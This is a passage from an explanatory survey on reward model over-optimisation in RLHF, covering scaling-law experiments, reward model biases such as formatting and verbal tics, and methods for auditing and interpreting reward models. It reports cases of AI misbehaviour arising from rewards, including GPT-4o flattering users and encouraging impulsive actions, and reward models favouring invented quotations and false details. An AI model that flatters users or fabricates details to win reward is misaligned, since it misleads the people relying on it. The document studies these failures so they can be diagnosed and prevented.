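A policy can pick up a tic that the reward model doesn't favour, if answers containing the tic score higher on average for some other reason. For example, if the reference policy says "Let's dive in" mostly in friendly answers, and the reward model favours friendliness, that phrase will spread along with the friendliness. So an auditor who finds a tic in a policy can't conclude that the reward model favours it. To test that, they would have to compare the reward model's scores for answers that differ only in the tic.

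The analysis of sycophancy and the figures in the table assume exact optimisation, which real training only approximates. A short run might leave the tic at 40% when the formula gives 94%.

### Why high scores tend to be overestimates

The tic is harmless, but many of a reward model's scoring errors make answers worse. Over-optimisation means training against a reward model past the point where real quality starts to fall, even though the score keeps rising. It begins because an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated, so choosing answers by score selects for both.

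Suppose a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's real quality plus the reward model's error, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winning answer will score about 2.5 points above average, but on average only half of that gain is real quality. In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error.

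If errors behaved this way throughout training, real quality would rise more slowly than the score but wouldn't fall. For quality to fall, something else must happen, such as the reward model becoming less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers in the preference data. For example, a reward model with a length bonus might keep rewarding extra words after they stop helping.

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation, but measuring it with people is expensive because it takes many judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-weight one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with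 the gold model.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed these formulas:

- choosing the best of n answers: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly errors erode them. In the formula for choosing the best of n answers, the gain peaks at a² / 4b, when d = a / 2b. Halving b would therefore let a developer optimise twice as far before reaching the peak and gain twice as much. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

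A policy with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. So the larger policy didn't over-optimise any faster, at least at these sizes.

These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not whether those labels match what people want. If annotators wrongly favour confident answers, a gold model trained on their choices will also score those answers too highly. The gold-score curve also doesn't show changes that leave quality unaffected. A phrase such as "Let's dive in" could spread to nearly every answer before the gold score peaked, so stopping training at the peak wouldn't prevent its overuse.

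### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models reduce over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the over-optimisation coefficient b fell steadily as the reward model grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra data helps. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion weights. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and used the reward models to pick among them.

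The highest gold score a reward model could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under the theoretical formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 41%. The pattern held when added noise reversed a third of the labels.

The plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They chose the best of many sampled answers, or reweighted the samples to imitate the best policy. Neither method shows what happens when a policy learns to write answers that the reference policy would almost never produce.

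Fresh comparisons may be more useful than a larger batch collected at the start, because they cover the answers the policy has recently learned to give. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the kind of retraining that Bai and colleagues did every week. They ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy, again with a larger reward model comparing the answers in place of people.

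In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, which suggests that a better reward model doesn't necessarily undo behaviour the policy learned from a worse one.

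### Ensembles

Developers can score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models, hoping that the models won't all make the same mistake. They can then average the scores, take the lowest one, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, taking the lowest score guards against over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the answer. But it can also make the policy perform worse.

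Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. With reward models of 70 million weights, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million weights, both averaging and taking the lowest score did much better, and came close to training one reward model on all the data. These models are tiny by current standards, so it isn't clear whether ensembles of large reward models would help more or less.

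An ensemble can't correct a bias that all its members share. Suppose three reward models add bonuses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the phrase "Let's dive in". Taking the lowest score still leaves a bonus of 0.4. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy then uses the phrase in 86% of answers, compared with 94% for a bonus of 0.5. Penalising disagreement wouldn't help much, since the three models nearly agree. Reward models are especially likely to share biases if they were trained on the same comparisons or built from the same base model.

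### What the KL penalty can and can't do

With a large enough beta, the KL penalty will prevent almost any change to the policy, including improvements. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't stop the errors while allowing the improvements. Policies trained with and without it had the same gold score at the same divergence, so it worked much like stopping the training early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

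Later work suggests why the penalty is so blunt. *ARMOR* (2026) tested it in long training runs, at the stage where over-optimisation appears. The penalty discourages answers that the reference policy would rarely give, but it does not discourage a policy from abandoning other acceptable answers. At ordinary penalty strengths, the policy narrowed to fewer ways of reasoning and performed worse. With a beta of 1, the penalty discouraged all changes alike. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes the pull towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pull and needs careful tuning.

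Spreading the tic from 10% of answers to all of them adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed divergence grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons. Such a limit might suit overall quality and still easily allow the tic. Their recommendation comes from selecting among sampled answers, though, and Gao's team found that reinforcement learning requires far more divergence for a similar gain.

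### Following a bias from the data to the policy

Researchers have to control the preference data, the reward model and the policy together to show that a bias passes from the data to the policy. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) did this for bold text and lists.

The researchers started with machine-labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback and removed every sample that contained the formatting being tested. Then they added a small number of comparisons in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models on these mixtures and tested each one on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting.

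| Added comparisons, relative to the original data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The 0.7% amounts to at most about 500 comparisons. So few can have such a large effect because, after the filtering, almost nothing else in the data was relevant to formatting, and the added pairs all showed the same preference. A real dataset would usually contain other comparisons that weaken the effect. Like other win rates, these don't show how many points the formatting added to the score.

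Zhang and colleagues next trained policies with these reward models. In one experiment, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Because the reward model chose the pairs, its biases could reach the policy even through DPO.

All the trained policies used more bold text and lists than the original Llama model, including the policy whose reward model had seen no added comparisons. The result is hard to interpret because the original model already used a lot of both formats, which made formatted answers easy to reinforce, and Zhang and colleagues had built the reward models from the same model. The extra formatting could have come from the reward model's slight remaining preference for bold, or from formatted answers scoring higher for some other reason.

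Comparing the policies gives better evidence. The one whose reward model had seen extra bold text ended up using more bold than the one whose reward model hadn't. Both policies had the same base model and training method, so the base model can't explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a starting model that used much less formatting. They compared ordinary DPO with PPO and with iterative DPO, which generates new answers in each round. Both PPO and iterative DPO increased formatting more than ordinary DPO did. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had reached about the level that ordinary DPO reached with 60,000. Later rounds increased formatting further, probably because the policy kept producing new formatted answers that the reward model favoured.

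The experiment therefore supports each step from data to reward model to policy, at least for formatting and for models of this size. Formatting is unusually easy to learn, since a policy can add asterisks without any new knowledge of the subject. Political views or a preference for agency over relationships might not pass to the policy as easily.

### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI has described two cases in which rewards appear to have given a deployed model an unwanted habit. In one, an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

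According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

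A modest change in how a developer weights two reward signals can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.5 points, while user ratings raise it by 1 point. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.2 points. If they count for half, it raises the score by 0.25 points. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference policy that flatters in 10% of answers, the best policy would flatter in about 1.5% of answers under the first weighting and 58% under the second. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.

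OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in such a trial.

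OpenAI says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong. Both could be right, because a signal can detect bad answers well and still rank pleasant ones poorly.

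### The goblins

The other case is closer to the verbal tic example. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed odd references to goblins and gremlins, so the team checked those words as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

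The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. ChatGPT was instructed to use playful language when users chose Nerdy, which explained part of the difference.

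OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. This figure shows how widespread the preference was but not how large. Creature metaphors may also have appeared mostly in answers that were more playful in other ways, so the higher scores could partly reflect the playfulness that the signal was supposed to reward.

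OpenAI refers to a "reward signal" but doesn't say whether a trained reward model produced it. An LLM judge with a rubric for nerdy, playful answers could have favored the same outputs. So the case shows that a reward can have unintended effects, but not that a learned reward model is more prone to them than other scoring methods.

The habit also spread to answers that had never received the Nerdy reward. OpenAI tracked creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers containing these words had tripled from 3% to 9%, the share of other answers containing them might have tripled from 0.05% to 0.15%.

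A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so adjusting them to produce more goblins in answers to Nerdy prompts can also produce more elsewhere. Someone who checked only the rewards for ordinary prompts would not find the cause of those extra goblins. The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this spread because it treats each prompt separately. Under the formula, a reward given only for Nerdy prompts would leave the answers to all other prompts unchanged.

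### How reused answers keep a habit going

Developers often use one model's answers to train the next. OpenAI thinks this can create a feedback loop. If a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, the policy starts producing the tic more often. Developers then fine-tune the next model on examples that include those answers, which makes it more likely to use the tic from the start.

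The earlier example shows how quickly such a loop could amplify a tic. With a bonus of 0.5 and a beta of 0.5, one round of training raises "Let's dive in" from 10% to 23% of answers. If the next reference policy copies that rate, a second round raises it to 45% and a third to 69%. Each round's policy stays fairly close to its own reference policy, and the KL penalty doesn't measure how far the rate has moved from the original 10%. If the developer then removes the bonus, the rate stays at 69%, because the penalty holds the policy near a reference policy that uses the phrase at that rate.

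New human judgments could break the loop, but they become less informative about a tic as it spreads. Once 99% of answers contain the tic, only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs will have one answer with it and one without. Annotators who dislike the tic would then have few chances to choose an answer without it, unless the developer deliberately wrote such answers.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with a surprising number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company didn't report how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the original reward, and finding the words in the data doesn't show how much each contributed.

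In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

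## Testing a reward model from the outside

OpenAI traced the goblin mentions partly by comparing the rewards for answers with and without creature words. A developer can make the same comparison before training a policy, using only the reward model's scores, not its weights. But the developer must first think of the feature to test for. Researchers have recently begun using language models to suggest such features.

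### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength for a feature as the average difference in score over many such pairs:

bias strength = average of [r(x, answer with the feature) − r(x, answer without it)].

If three pairs have score differences of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.6, the bias strength is 0.3. Taking differences cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Unlike a win rate, bias strength measures how many points a feature is worth, which determines its effect on the policy.

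To test how a reward model responds to a feature such as politeness, researchers usually have a language model rewrite an answer to add or remove that feature. Comparing existing answers with and without it would be misleading, because polite answers may also be longer. But the language model changes other things too. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that even minor changes to the input can push the accuracy of leading reward models below chance, so a stray edit can easily distort the result.

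Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if beginning with a vowel had lowered the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gave the correct effect of zero.

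Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting in their tests of lists and jargon. The method works if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length this way than by comparing existing answers, and suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, later tested five strong reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

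### An automatic search for biases

Bharadwaj's team chose five features to test in advance. Wang and colleagues wanted to find biases that nobody had thought to test for. Exhaustive token search does this for one-word answers, and they wanted to do it for answers of ordinary length.

Wang's team wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and medical advice, and had language models turn each one into a set of user prompts. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion weights answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The team then gave another language model several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and asked it to propose features that might explain the differences in score. To draw attention to features that people would dislike, they first reversed the scores, so the answers the reward model had scored highest appeared to be the worst. They also didn't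 mention reward models, so that the language model wouldn't just list biases described in its training data.

Wang and colleagues then tested each proposed feature by having a language model rewrite answers to add it while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scored the original and rewritten answers, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose between them. They count a feature as a bias if its bias strength is above zero but the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. They used an LLM judge because asking people about hundreds of features would be too expensive.

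The search kept the features on which the reward model and the judge disagreed most. A language model wrote four variations of each, and these went through the same tests. After five rounds, Wang's team tested the remaining features on new prompts, with rewrites by three different models. The team then removed duplicates and any features that people wouldn't mind.

In most pairs, the answer without the feature was the original, because few original answers had the feature. This saved money but lost the protection of double rewriting. Using three rewriters helps only if they don't all make the same unwanted changes.

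### What the search found

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. An effect counted only if it appeared with at least two of the three rewriters.

The result that surprised them most was a preference for triple spaces between words, found with questions about political opinions. The search reached it in four steps, with these results on small batches of prompts:

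| Feature | Bias strength | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The search took this direction because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with typos or repeated words and higher scores to answers with extra spaces. None of the original answers had triple spaces, so the language model couldn't have derived that idea from comparing them and must have produced it by varying an earlier one.

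The search also suggested that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a short quotation from a named official or organisation. In one pair, the user asks whether an update to the video game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC players play together. In the original answer, the assistant says it can't verify this. The rewriter added a made-up quotation from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes".

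Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they tested a more general feature that they wrote by hand: the answer includes specific false details that aren't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the answers with them in only 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that annotators would choose the answer with the false details.

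Wang's team didn't train a policy on the reward model, and they warn that a policy may never learn some of these biases because it would hardly ever produce the relevant text. Suppose a reference policy uses triple spaces in one answer in a million and invents details in 5% of its answers about fictitious events. If every answer with one of these features gets that feature's average bonus and beta is 0.5, the best policy will use triple spaces in about two answers in a million but invent details in 89% of its answers about fictitious events, so the triple-space bias is probably less important, even though it is stranger.

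Wang and colleagues also measured some well-known formatting preferences without using the search, and found that a preference can depend on the kind of prompt. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to responses with bold text but showed no clear preference for lists. When the prompts all asked for how-to guides, it also showed a strong preference for lists, which a developer who tested only the broad mixture would have missed.

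### What the search can miss

A search for disagreements between a reward model and a judge can overlook the verbal tics that make a chatbot tiresome, because a feature counts as a bias only if the judge disfavors it. On Python questions, ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.92 points, with little difference between rewriters. Claude, the judge, favored neither version, so the phrase didn't count as a bias. But if a reference policy used it in 10% of answers, the best policy at a beta of 0.5 would use it in 41%.

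To test whether the search misses more serious biases, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward three features that a simple program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. One copy of an ordinary reward model added a fixed bonus to the scores of answers with the feature, and a second copy, serving as the judge, subtracted the same amount. They added random noise to both sets of scores to represent everything else that might affect them. They then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature.

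The search often succeeded, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Success depended more on how many of the sampled answers had the feature, and was highest when the sample included a fair share of answers both with and without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread biases.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the test covered only the first step, in which a language model proposes features, and each condition had just ten trials. All three planted features are also common chatbot habits, so if the language model proposed them even when the scores barely reflected them, it may have been guessing from general knowledge. The test doesn't show how often the search would find something as odd as triple spaces.

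A feature's measured effect can also depend on which rewriter adds it to the responses. One candidate bias was toward responses that claim to have run a search and report what it found. This feature raised the score by 2.68 points in one rewriter's versions, but by only 0.67 and 0.19 in the others'. Perhaps the first rewriter wrote more convincing reports, or changed something else that raised the score.

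One way around the problem of description is to search directly for answers that a reward model misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards such answers, then retrained the reward model on them. They report that this made reward models 35–45% more robust on average. But anyone who wants to understand the bias still has to work out what the misjudged answers have in common.

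The judge, Claude, is the weakest part of Wang's test. Claude is also trained partly on preferences, and the search finds only biases that Claude doesn't share with the reward model. If both favor a confident tone, that bias won't appear on the list, however much the tone misleads people.

LLM judges have biases. In *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote wrong answers to include features that a judge might favour, while keeping them wrong. When a small Llama model judged the rewritten answers against correct ones, its average error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. On a harder benchmark built with the same method, four of five leading models did no better than chance. That benchmark was designed to fool judges, so it is weak evidence of how often they go wrong on ordinary answers. Triple spaces are also much easier to spot than a subtle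 mistake in a proof.

Wang's team expected the choice of judge to matter little, because they thought people would clearly dislike the features the team had found. That seems right for invented quotations. But another of the 17 candidates is telling a user who believes in a conspiracy theory to consider seeing a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some people would find this condescending and others kind, and only a study with human judges could show which reaction is more common.

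### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

Wang's search produces a list of separate faults, while OpenAI has tried to describe a reward model's preferences as a whole. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, a method that trains a language model to write a rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices.

The language model writes many candidate rubrics. An LLM judge then uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers that the reward model has already scored. A rubric earns a higher reward the closer the judge's probabilities are to the reward model's, and reinforcement learning makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce such rubrics. If the reward model gives one answer a 62% chance of winning, a judge that gives it 62% is a better match than one that gives it 99%, though both pick the same answer. Between rounds, ARGO also revises the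 rubric-writing model's instructions based on which attempts worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well.

The rubric for the general users' reward model put relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy. It described code, lists and names as highly valued "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. According to the rubric, the reward model also seemed to reward a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise, and might penalise refusing to guess. The rubric for the experts' reward model emphasised following instructions and getting facts right. It ranked a short refusal above an invented story and penalised answers that claimed to have done something the chatbot couldn't do, such as sending an email.

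A policy trained on the general users' reward model might therefore learn to agree with people and make things up, much as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o flattered them. But Sodhi and colleagues point out that the two groups also saw different prompts and answers. If the general users asked more often for lists of film titles and the experts about medicines, the rubrics could differ even if both groups had the same standards.

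In another test, OpenAI used a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked. The rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether a page worked. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken. It may still have learned the raters' choices accurately, since they were judging appearance. Using such a score to train a policy to build web pages is risky, though, because users need the buttons to work.

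### How much a rubric explains

For general users, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices reached an accuracy of about 76%, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on users' own choices. Elsewhere in their post, Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as how often the judge, following the rubric, agrees with the reward model on held-out comparisons. The 76% fits that definition, but they don't say outright whether the 64% measures agreement with the reward model or with users.

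They think the gap arises because the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. That is plausible, but if both figures measure agreement with the reward model, rubrics trained on its choices had an obvious advantage. If the 64% measures agreement with users, the two figures measure different things. Either way, the figures don't show that the first set of rubrics describes what users want better than the second.

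At 76% accuracy, the rubric and the reward model disagree on about one comparison in four. This might not matter if the disagreements were all between answers with nearly equal scores. But if they were concentrated in one area, such as medical questions, they would matter a great deal, because the rubric might describe the reward model badly there despite its average accuracy.

High agreement can also hide a rare preference. In the earlier example, a stock phrase worth 2 points appeared in about one pair in 5,000 before training and could spread to 69% of answers afterwards. A rubric that omitted the phrase would lose at most 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, so ARGO's training would put almost no pressure on the writer to include it.

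Some of the agreement may not come from the rubric. A capable judge already prefers relevant, accurate and well-organised answers, so it would probably match many of the reward model's choices without instructions. The rubrics for the experts' reward model also became less explicit as they became more accurate. Early versions had detailed rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 for an invented citation. Later versions dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria, so more of the scoring depended on another network that nobody can read.

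Even perfect agreement on ordinary answers wouldn't show that the reward model uses the criteria in the rubric. A rubric might list "accuracy" while the reward model, like the one imagined earlier, only counts citations. ARGO can suggest criteria, but testing them requires counterfactual pairs. For example, a developer could add invented citations to an answer and see whether the score rises.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *RewardExplainer*. They gave GPT-4o two answers, told it which one a reward model had scored higher, and asked it to name behaviours that might explain the difference. They then had another language model add each behaviour to the losing answer and remove it from the winning one. If the behaviour explains the difference, adding it should raise the losing answer's score and removing it should lower the winning answer's score.

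For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations correctly predicted which answer the model chose 74.6% of the time, but only 35.6% of the explanations passed both tests. He et al. then trained a small language model to write explanations, using the results of such tests as feedback. Its explanations correctly predicted 91.6% of the choices, but only 48.4% of the explanations passed both tests.

Prediction is easier partly because the explainer is told which answer won. It can name any feature that the winner has and the loser lacks, whether or not that feature affects the reward model's score. Some correct explanations probably failed too, because the rewriting was clumsy or because a behaviour mattered only in combination with others. The other 51.6% were therefore not necessarily false, but a convincing explanation that predicts well can still name the wrong cause.

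Imperfect explanations can still be useful. He's team used 50 pairs scored by another reward model to identify six suspected biases, such as padding and repeating the user's details back to them. They then retrained the reward model on comparisons in which the rejected answer had one of these features. Its score on a benchmark of misleading answers rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the biases accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

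OpenAI hopes that developers will use rubrics to correct a reward as well as inspect it. A developer who disliked general users' preference for confident answers could delete the line rewarding confidence from the rubric, then train a policy using a judge that follows the edited version. But Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such edits would improve the policy. The judge might still favour confidence after the line is removed, or the policy might earn the same reward by accepting the user's premise. Replacing the reward model with the judge would also discard whatever the rubric had failed to capture, including preferences the developer wanted to keep. Sodhi and colleagues propose editing a rubric, training a policy on the result and measuring whether the unwanted behaviour declines without causing new problems.

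## Looking inside reward models and building readable ones

Counterfactual pairs and extracted rubrics require only a reward model's scores. A developer who also has the weights can investigate which parts of the network produced a score. Tracing an output back to parts of the network is, in one respect, easier for a reward model than for a chatbot.

### A score as a sum of contributions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A chatbot scores every possible next token, so you have to pick a token before you can measure what a layer contributed. A reward model produces only one score, a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list. Because that list is the sum of what the layers added, the score also splits into one contribution from each component of the model, if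 we ignore a rescaling step just before the end.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and three components add to it in turn.

| Component | What it adds to the list | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.4 and −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.0 and 0.7 | 1.3 |

By this count, A raised the score and B lowered it. But C runs last, and its output depends on what A and B added, so the table doesn't show how the score would change if either were removed. C might make up for a missing A by contributing 1.6, in which case removing A would lower the score only from 1.3 to 1.2. Or C might add nothing unless B has run, in which case removing B would lower the score to 0.8, even though B's own contribution was negative.

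### Contributions and causes in two reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents an open-source library that measures contributions and the effects of interventions. One tool applies the final weights to the running list after every layer to show where in the network a preference for one answer appears. Another lists each component's contribution, as in the table. A third, activation patching, replaces a component's output for one answer with its output for another, reruns the rest of the network and records the change in score.

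Nadaf tested the library on an ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and on ArmoRM, which combines 19 named scores. Each model scored about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench. In the Skywork model, the gap between the two answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the 32 layers. In both models, one part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness).

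Patching ranked the components very differently. For one helpfulness pair, that part of the Skywork model's last layer contributed 5.6 points, more than any other component, but replacing its output hardly changed the score. Replacing the output of the same part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points. The rank correlation between components' contributions and their effects under patching averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. It would be close to 1 if the largest contributors also mattered most under patching. Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a missing late layer, as C did for A, while nothing downstream can replace an early one.

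These averages come from three pairs per model, one in each category, because patching every component takes about half an hour per pair, while listing the contributions takes ten seconds. They show that the two measures can disagree badly, but not how often. The 30-point change also looks too large to reflect a preference, since the average gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers was 6.4. Swapping an early output probably gave the later layers a mix of two answers that would never occur in normal use. The experiment is therefore better evidence against treating contributions as causes than for locating preferences in the first layer.

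Nadaf also looked for directions in the list that represent concepts, by comparing the activations (the numbers in the list) for answers with and without each concept. Adding one unit of the "confidence" direction raised the Skywork model's score by about 0.77 points, and adding one unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so the two directions may share something more general that raises the score, and their names may be misleading even though both directions affect it.

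### Breaking activations into features

A single component handles many topics, and so does each number in the list, because a network seems to represent more features than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate these features. It rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from it:

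features = the K largest entries of W1 × (list − b), with the rest set to zero

rebuilt list = W2 × features + b.

Training adjusts W1, W2 and b to make the rebuilt list match the original. Because only K features can be active at once, each feature tends to become specific to a subject or style. Researchers then gather the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a person or a language model to name the feature.

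The names given to features vary in quality. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes one feature that responds cleanly to mathematical symbols and another that responds to words such as "think" and "must" but also to common function words. It does not claim that either feature causes good reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that features can also duplicate or absorb one another if the training settings are poor. No one can be sure that the list of features is complete, either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that one team thought its features were orders of magnitude short of a complete set, without saying precisely what a complete set would be.

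### Using features to find influential comparisons

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion weights on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then applied a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each feature, they summed its activity over all the preferred answers and over all the rejected ones, then divided the difference between the two sums by their total plus a constant. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got the top rating.

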